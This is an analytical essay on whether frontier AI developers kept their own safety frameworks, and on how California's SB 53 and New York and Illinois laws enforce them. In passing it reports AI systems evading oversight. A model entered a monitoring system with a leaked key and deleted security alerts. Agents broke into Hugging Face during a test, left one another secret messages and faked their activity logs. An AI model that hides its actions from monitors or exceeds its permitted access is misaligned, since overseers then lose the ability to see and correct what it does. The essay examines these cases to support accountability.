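Four of Calvin's points were about speed and scale. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to accelerate its research, and let Claude lead 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Two points were about the company's rules. Version 3 of its responsible scaling policy had dropped the promise to slow down or stop on its own, and a separate compliance document contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. The other three,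 about politics, were a letter to Congress, later retracted, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei's list also had nine entries, in Mowshowitz's summary:

- support for SB 53, at a time when regulating AI was politically risky
- strict biological safeguards
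- the delay of Mythos
- an essay on AI policy
- a clash with the US Department of War
- support for export controls on chips
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control
- detailed public reports on its models
- a contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund

He said Calvin's points about speed and scale described ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and he defended the two rule changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the political matters better and took responsibility for them.

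Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list had required substantial sacrifices from Anthropic. But he thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He held to this view after the November announcements, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term sacrifices and sometimes does not.

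Amodei's list is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its beliefs, but much weaker evidence that its framework binds the company. Only the biological safeguards and the Mythos delay involved restricting a model, and only the safeguards followed from a written threshold. Calvin's two points about the rules are more relevant to whether the framework binds Anthropic, because in both cases the company had chosen to promise less than it could have.

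Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when trading opened on the day of the November delay, Nolan reported, after falling below their initial price the week before. Investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice, which fits Amodei's long-held view that responsible behaviour is good for business. If he is right, though, each responsible act is weaker evidence that the company is making a sacrifice. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have caused the rise.

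### The four answers compared

In the table, "required" means required by the company's own published rules.

| Case | Was there a written trigger? | Did it fire? | Did the required action follow? | Would the company have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, because Anthropic could not rule the threshold out | Yes, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | Probably, but later |
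| OpenAI's first High models, July 2025 and February 2026 | Yes | Yes, as a precaution | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgement | Probably, at least in part |
| Claude Mythos Preview withheld, April 2026 | No | Not applicable | Nothing was required | Yes, it acted without a rule |
| OpenAI's pause of some training, August 2026 | Yes, the halt at Critical | Yes, but the date is debatable | Only in part, if it fired on 7 August | Probably, because of the break-in |
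| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Not in its framework, though its monitoring rules had a similar one | Not the framework's | The framework required nothing | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, on a forecast | In part, with the record of AI development unfinished | Yes, most of the work was already under way |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 to January 2027 | No published one | Not applicable | Nothing was required | Yes, it acted without a rule |
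| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced November 2026 | Yes, as an experiment | Not by the time of the announcement | Too early to tell | Unknown |

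## Disputes over whether companies kept their own rules

Since 2025, watchdog groups, legislators and former employees have accused several developers of breaking their own safety rules. To judge such an accusation, an outsider must find the clause the company allegedly broke, check that it was in force at the time, and establish what the company did. The company usually replies that the clause means something else or did not apply, and the outsider must then work out how much of that reply can be verified. Many accusations fail at the first step. The company may have broken a different promise, such as a pledge to a government, or done something alarming that it had never promised not to do.

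### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, and treated it as its first model with High ability in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its framework required at that level. SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

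The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force. For each threshold, it lists the ability, the harm it could lead to and the safeguards required. For the High threshold in cybersecurity, these safeguards include protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". They are meant to contain a model that pursues its own aims, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The dispute arose over a public release, but this clause covers OpenAI's own use of the model, so OpenAI could have broken it without selling the model to anyone.

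OpenAI had given its answer on launch day, in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

That reading has some basis. The words "in conjunction with" come from the neighbouring column of the same table, where OpenAI describes the harm. A model that can both hack and work alone for long periods might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. This is the only harm in that row that involves a misaligned model, so a reader could infer that the safeguard is only for models able to cause it.

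But the list of safeguards does not limit this safeguard to autonomous models, although it does limit others. For instance, it requires protection against misuse only for "external deployment". A limit to autonomous models could have been written in the same way. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and his is the more natural reading.

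Even OpenAI's reading required a decision about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this. It relied on indirect tests, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

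The system card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one, it set off security alerts, found a stray key in a log, used the key to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

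OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to two risks in the same document. It treated the hacking threshold as reached because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. Had it been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, found low rates of deceptive behaviour but more ability to sabotage AI research than in any model it had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument relied partly on that.

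OpenAI's actions are hardly in dispute. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitoring worked only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the formal safeguards report its framework calls for. So if the Midas Project is right about the clause, OpenAI fell short by its own account. Critics could establish these facts only because OpenAI had published them.

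The Midas Project's further argument is harder to answer. It said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Instead, OpenAI waited to explain the rule until the day it launched the first model the rule applied to. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, but it amended its policy under a fixed procedure, whereas OpenAI announced a narrower meaning without changing its text.

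No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dispute. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in a later version of the framework. It was preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The disputed clause is not in the Frontier Governance Framework, which has been OpenAI's framework under SB 53 since May.

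### Two more charges against OpenAI

OpenAI's argument about autonomy soon became harder to make. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks, after the model failed in new ways that the usual tests had not caught. The same week it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun in a security test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI could still have replied that a security test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", in which case the clause did not cover the situation in which the harm occurred.

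Experts also asked whether OpenAI should already have halted development, as it had promised to do if a model reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the break-in, but saw room for dispute because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough to meet the first condition.

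OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review. In August it announced that Astra might be Critical but presented this as separate from the break-in. That left it unclear whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the threshold, and so whether the company should have halted work in July.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The new charge concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts risks into tiers from one to three. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra since May without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance.

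This framework gives OpenAI more discretion than the February clause did. OpenAI committed to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere. It did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, and it describes most of its criteria for loss of control as exploratory.

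The missing tier hardly matters for hacking, because OpenAI defines tier three almost word for word as it defines Critical in its older framework, and it had publicly declared Astra Critical. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, so readers of the system cards got neither a tier nor an equivalent rating for that risk. The text supports the Midas Project's case less strongly here than it did in February, but the omission is more serious. OpenAI released its most capable model two months after its models had escaped from a test, and it published no rating for the risk that a model escapes human control.

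### Late and missing safety reports

Other disputes have been about when companies publish their test results. A system card, or model card, is the main evidence outsiders have of whether a developer followed its framework. But a company can promise to test every model before release without promising to publish the results by then.

| Release | First public safety report | Clause of its own framework | Other pledge |
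|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research tool, 2 February 2025 | 25 February | None identified | White House commitments of 2023, which set no deadline |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 16 April, with a fuller report on 28 April | No deadline for publishing results | Seoul commitments and White House commitments, which set no deadline |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | None planned | None identified in the version then in force | White House commitments, if the release was "significant" |
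| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | August | A draft that may not have covered the model | Seoul commitments |

Google's delay in publishing safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro attracted the most political attention. The company released the model to the public, calling this first release experimental, and took more than a month to publish detailed results. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

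In Seoul, the companies had promised to be open about how they were applying their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they had set no deadline for publishing each model's results. The parliamentarians had a strong argument that the delay went against the purpose of the pledge, since a safety report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for a month, but a weaker argument that it broke the pledge's wording. They also did not show that Google DeepMind had broken its own framework, which it could have followed in full while publishing nothing until April.

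xAI's case is murkier. Researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. The company had promised in its draft framework to share its results, but that draft covered only future models. Outsiders do not know when work on Grok 4 began, so they cannot tell whether the promise covered it. The clearest breach was of xAI's schedule, since it finished the framework three months late, after Grok 4 was out.

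OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and did not need one. The next day, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it promised to release test results for "major deployments". OpenAI did not break this promise when it released GPT-4.1, because it had not yet made it. An earlier promise might not have helped anyway, because OpenAI decides which deployments are major and set no deadline for the results.

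These omissions matter even if none clearly broke a framework. When a company publishes late, outsiders cannot tell at launch whether the model had reached a threshold or whether the required safeguards were ready. A company that had broken its framework would have reason to delay, but so would one that was merely short of time.

### What insiders said in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic also made accusations. They had information that outsiders lacked, but they mostly did not address whether the companies had followed their frameworks.

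On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the company's and the researchers' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

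Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator might still pass on something the rules forbid. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules to settle the matter. The dispute may make future breaches harder to discover, though it does not show that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI has since begun a pilot in which METR and others examine its models from inside the company, and these evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to speak freely.

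David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from Digital Market Reports, Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's view deserves particular weight because critics rely on those reports to judge whether OpenAI has complied. But calling the culture broken does not amount to alleging that a report was false or a safeguard was missing.

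Jacob Coxon made a broader complaint on resigning from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon was questioning whether the companies should be doing this work at all. Campos had argued in 2023 that a company could follow its policy exactly and still impose an unacceptable risk, so Coxon could be right even if Anthropic had kept every rule.

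In these reports, none of the five named a clause that a company had broken, so their testimony is better evidence about motives than about violations. Hearing that several of OpenAI's safety staff no longer trusted the company gives an outsider some reason to be more suspicious about whether it read an ambiguous rule honestly in February. This evidence is limited, because people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff, and satisfied employees seldom make the news.

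### Reporting channels and compliance reviews

Both companies have internal procedures for catching breaches. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised to track and investigate these reports and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if they prove correct, but it did not promise to tell the public what it finds. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. That would let them compare the group's advice with what the company did.

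OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework added a yearly assessment, and the first one for California is due by January 2027. OpenAI described it mainly as a check on whether the framework is still adequate in light of new laws, better models and recent incidents. It promised a plan to correct any failure to follow the rules, but only for the European Union's code of practice. The company's legal department oversees updates to the framework and decides which factors the assessment considers. Lawyers are good at noticing when conduct does not match a text, but they also have a duty to defend the company, and a written finding that it broke its own framework could be used against it in court.

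Anthropic has had a system for reporting breaches of its policy since 2024. In March 2026 it published a revised version that had been in force internally since February. The revision added more ways to report a breach and let employees ask informally whether something might be one. The informal option could be useful, since asking a question is easier than accusing a colleague and many of these disputes are about what a rule means.

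Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of its procedures, which would come closer to an independent judgement on compliance than anything OpenAI has promised in its frameworks. But as of the 26 May 2026 entry in its public log of policy updates, Anthropic had reported no result from such a review there. METR's reviews that year covered the reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Reports rather than its procedures.

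The only compliance findings in that log are four shortfalls that Anthropic reported about itself in 2024. Outsiders could not have found those, so two years without another published list is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report that it had left its biological weapons classifiers off contractors' conversations for eleven months. A serious lapse could therefore go unreported for nearly a year, even at a company with better reporting rules than most.

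### Why the disputes stay unresolved

Almost every dispute was about the meaning of a few vague words: whether a safeguard depended on autonomy, whether a flaw was severe enough, whether a rating was "practicable" or a release "major". Some vagueness is unavoidable in rules about models that do not exist yet. But courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which gives the drafter a reason to write clearly, whereas developers have had a reason to write vaguely. OpenAI, for example, wrote the clause about misalignment, decided what it meant, chose the tests for autonomy and judged the results, and it lost nothing by having been unclear.

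Critics can't do the job of a judge. The Midas Project can compare documents, but it cannot test a model or question staff, and it chooses its cases to hold companies to account. Parliamentarians can write letters. METR has had much better access, but on terms it agreed with the companies, and it has no authority to declare a breach.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are accurate, the state's subpoenas had produced little information about OpenAI's compliance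 that was not already public.

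## How far state law makes the frameworks binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. The California Legislature gave its reasons in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), writing that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them told the public enough. Supporters of responsible scaling policies had hoped in 2023 that company promises would become law, though the value of this change depends on what the law requires companies to promise.

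### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All developers of these models have some duties, but only large developers must have a framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without a framework.

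A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. It has to describe its approach to ten subjects:

- recognised technical standards
- capability thresholds
- safeguards
- reviews before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
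- safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from internal use, including models that get around the company's oversight

SB 53 covers smaller catastrophes than the companies' policies usually do. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set its threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

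The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy went further and required the company to publish changes before they took effect. Under the statute, a company could apparently relax a rule, rely on the new version at once and tell the public up to 30 days later. The attorney general might argue that a company must follow its published text until it publishes a new one, but the statute does not settle the point.

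SB 53 is stricter about test results. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and what else it did to follow its framework by the time it releases a new frontier model. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would now probably be illegal. For models it uses internally, a large developer instead sends unpublished summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

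The ban on misleading statements covers more than the framework, so a statement in a blog post or a voluntary policy could also violate it. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. But a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith, so the law covers deliberate safety-washing much better than sincere safety-washing.

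Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of the model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

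This definition mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was physically hurt, which rules out most of the definition. The deception category arguably applied, because the test was about hacking rather than deception and, as Mission Local reported, METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But somebody would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

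SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report a breach if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. These protections also don't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Employees in other jobs keep whatever protection California's general whistleblower law gives them.

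A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a required safeguard that is missing for a hundred days might be one violation or a hundred. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

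### What the law leaves to the company

In September 2025, an analysis for the California Assembly summarised a company's main duty as explaining "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The company still makes nearly all the decisions that determine how safe its models are.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A description of how it defines and tests them | Where to set them |
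| Safeguards | A description of how it applies them in light of the tests | Which ones to use, and how well they must work |
| Release or extensive internal use | A description of how it reviews the risk and the safeguards first | How much risk to accept |
| Outside assessment | A description of how it uses third parties | Whom to hire, what they may see and, arguably, whether to hire anyone |
| Security of model weights | A description of its practices | Which attackers to guard against |
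| Pausing | Nothing | Whether to promise a pause at all |

A framework could require three executives to meet before the company releases a model that can help build a biological weapon. The company would comply by holding the meeting, even if it then released the model.

So the law is strict only where a company has made a specific promise. If Tarn, the invented developer, promises not to release a model above a certain test score and then releases one, the attorney general can prove the breach with the framework and the test results. If Tarn had instead promised "appropriate" safeguards for models with "significant" hacking ability, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that Tarn's judgement was so poor that it amounted to breaking the promise.

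### Would dropping a pause commitment break the law?

Anthropic replaced its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, not quite eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not the document it had chosen as its framework under the law. But suppose it had been. A court would then have had to ask several questions:

1. Was the change material? Almost certainly, since the promise opened the old policy.
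2. Did Anthropic publish the new text and a justification within 30 days? Yes, it published both.
3. Was the justification good enough? The statute requires a justification but sets no standard for one, and no official has to approve it.
4. Did the new text still cover the ten subjects? It could do so without any promise to pause, because pausing is not one of them.
5. Did Anthropic break the old promise before replacing it? Only if it had trained or released a model that the old text forbade. Nobody is known to have shown that it did.

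On these answers, Anthropic would not have broken the law. Nor would it have done so in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, because SB 53 has no rule against amending a commitment just before it would apply.

Anthropic could have broken the law if events had gone slightly differently. If it had trained a forbidden model in January and changed the rule in February, it would have violated its framework in January. It would also have broken the law if it had knowingly given false reasons for the change. A company that promises to pause without intending to might be making a misleading statement about how it manages risk, but the attorney general would probably need internal messages to prove it.

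SB 53 therefore does little to stop companies from weakening their rules. A single breach can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law makes rewriting a rule hardly any harder, so Tarn would still rewrite a rule that was expensive to follow. Legislators could have changed this by delaying weaker rules for six months, since a company with a finished model would then have to comply with the existing rule or hold the model back.

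### Why companies keep a separate legal document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the new law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework.

There are good reasons to keep two documents. Anthropic's voluntary policy has had no threshold for cyberattacks since version 3.0, but some cyberattacks are catastrophic risks under SB 53, so the company has to cover them elsewhere. SB 53 also covers far smaller catastrophes than the voluntary policy does. And if a company could be fined for breaking any commitment in its voluntary policy, it would have reason to delete the ambitious ones. Anthropic might never have published its Roadmap goals, for example, if missing one had been illegal.

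But the split also means that the law does not require the company to keep its best-known promises. For example, the clause at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is missing from the document OpenAI now uses to comply with SB 53. OpenAI had other reasons for writing a new document, including European rules, so the omission does not show that it was trying to escape the clause.

Requiring a company to follow its own framework does give it a reason to promise less. Tarn gains nothing under SB 53 by adding a definite promise to its legal framework and keeping it, and it can be fined if it breaks the promise. If it leaves the promise out, it is safe as long as it still describes some approach to the subject, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it out. Calvin complained in October that Anthropic's compliance document contained nothing binding about models used inside the company, which fits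 this pattern. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage that risk but doesn't require the description to include a promise.

Since January, Anthropic has published much more about its risks while promising less about what it will do. This is roughly what one would expect under SB 53, which punishes broken promises and misleading statements but not frank admissions. The law is probably a minor cause, though, because Anthropic explained its February rewrite mainly by competition and had loosened several promises before the law existed.

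### Did the frameworks displace a stronger law?

California came close to enacting a much stricter law, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and the later SB 53. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, SB 1047 would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee them. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* adds that companies would have been liable for harms their models caused and would have needed a "kill switch". SB 53 contains none of these provisions.

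Wasil warned in 2023 that company policies might prevent a law like this. The best evidence for that would be an official who rejected the bill because the companies already had frameworks. Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, as quoted in the Assembly analysis. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that safety protocols must be adopted. He objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His stated reasons may not be his real ones, but they do not support the claim that frameworks prevented the bill from becoming law.

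Opposition from politicians and companies is a simpler explanation. Pho reports that eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the bill, and OpenAI's leaders opposed it.

A weaker version of Wasil's claim is more plausible. When Wiener tried again, the companies' frameworks were a ready-made model for a law that required less of the companies, and the legislature cited the frameworks in its findings. Without them, California might have passed a stronger law on the second attempt, or none at all. Wiener, who wrote the vetoed SB 1047 and is not a neutral judge of it, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the difference between the two bills has already mattered in one case.

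### Lobbying for and against

SB 53 had support from one leading developer, Anthropic, and opposition from others. Its sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, Maginative reports. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, found that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Another analysis for the California Legislature lists the late changes. They include:

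- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- excusing misleading statements if the company made them reasonably and in good faith
- limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- keeping assessments of internally used models from the public

The final law also omits the independent audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030. Several of these changes affect the provisions that mattered most in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test and no one was injured.

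OpenAI also wanted California to accept compliance with outside frameworks as compliance with the state's own rules. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds objected that this would replace the state's safety requirements rather than align them with others. The final law allows a much smaller substitution. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's incident reports, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

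OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have learned from the incident, but it also had an investigation to fear, and any new rule would apply to its competitors too. Campos's 2023 prediction that companies would press governments to adopt a weak version describes OpenAI's conduct in 2025 better than its conduct in 2026.

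### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have passed laws broadly similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for large developers. Faster reports would give officials a better chance to act during an incident, provided the law covers it.

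Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its more important change is an audit requirement that begins in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Under SB 53, outsiders depend mostly on what a company publishes and what its employees report. An auditor can examine records the company would never publish. A good auditor might have found sooner that Anthropic was running contractors' conversations without its biological weapons classifiers.

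Audits still would not make a lax framework strict. An auditor who checks whether Tarn held its meeting of executives will report that it did. Audits would make a company safer than it chose to be only if the auditor judged whether its thresholds and safeguards were adequate and somebody had the power to act on that judgment.

### Enforcement so far

California is not known to have fined anyone for breaking a framework. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that state lawmakers called it "unclear" whether companies were following the law. The first official figures are due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must report on safety incidents and the attorney general on whistleblowers' complaints. Both reports will combine the cases and leave out names, so they may not show which companies were involved.

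California's most serious action against a developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

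Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

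The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53 in this case. The state had already said that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 provides only fines for a broken framework, whereas Bonta wants a court to use the older laws to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and repay money it improperly obtained. The older laws' fines are smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two defendants, the state would have to prove 200 violations by each to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

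If the suit succeeds, it could make voluntary promises riskier to break, which would give every developer more reason to keep them but also to promise less. The state argues in part that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were deceptive. If a court agreed, it would be enforcing statements that no AI law required OpenAI to make.

A private suit from the same month goes further. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from their models. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. If a court accepted this argument, it could restrain a developer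 that had fully followed its framework. The ruling could also make companies less frank about the dangers, which would undo some of the good that SB 53 does.

### The federal position

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

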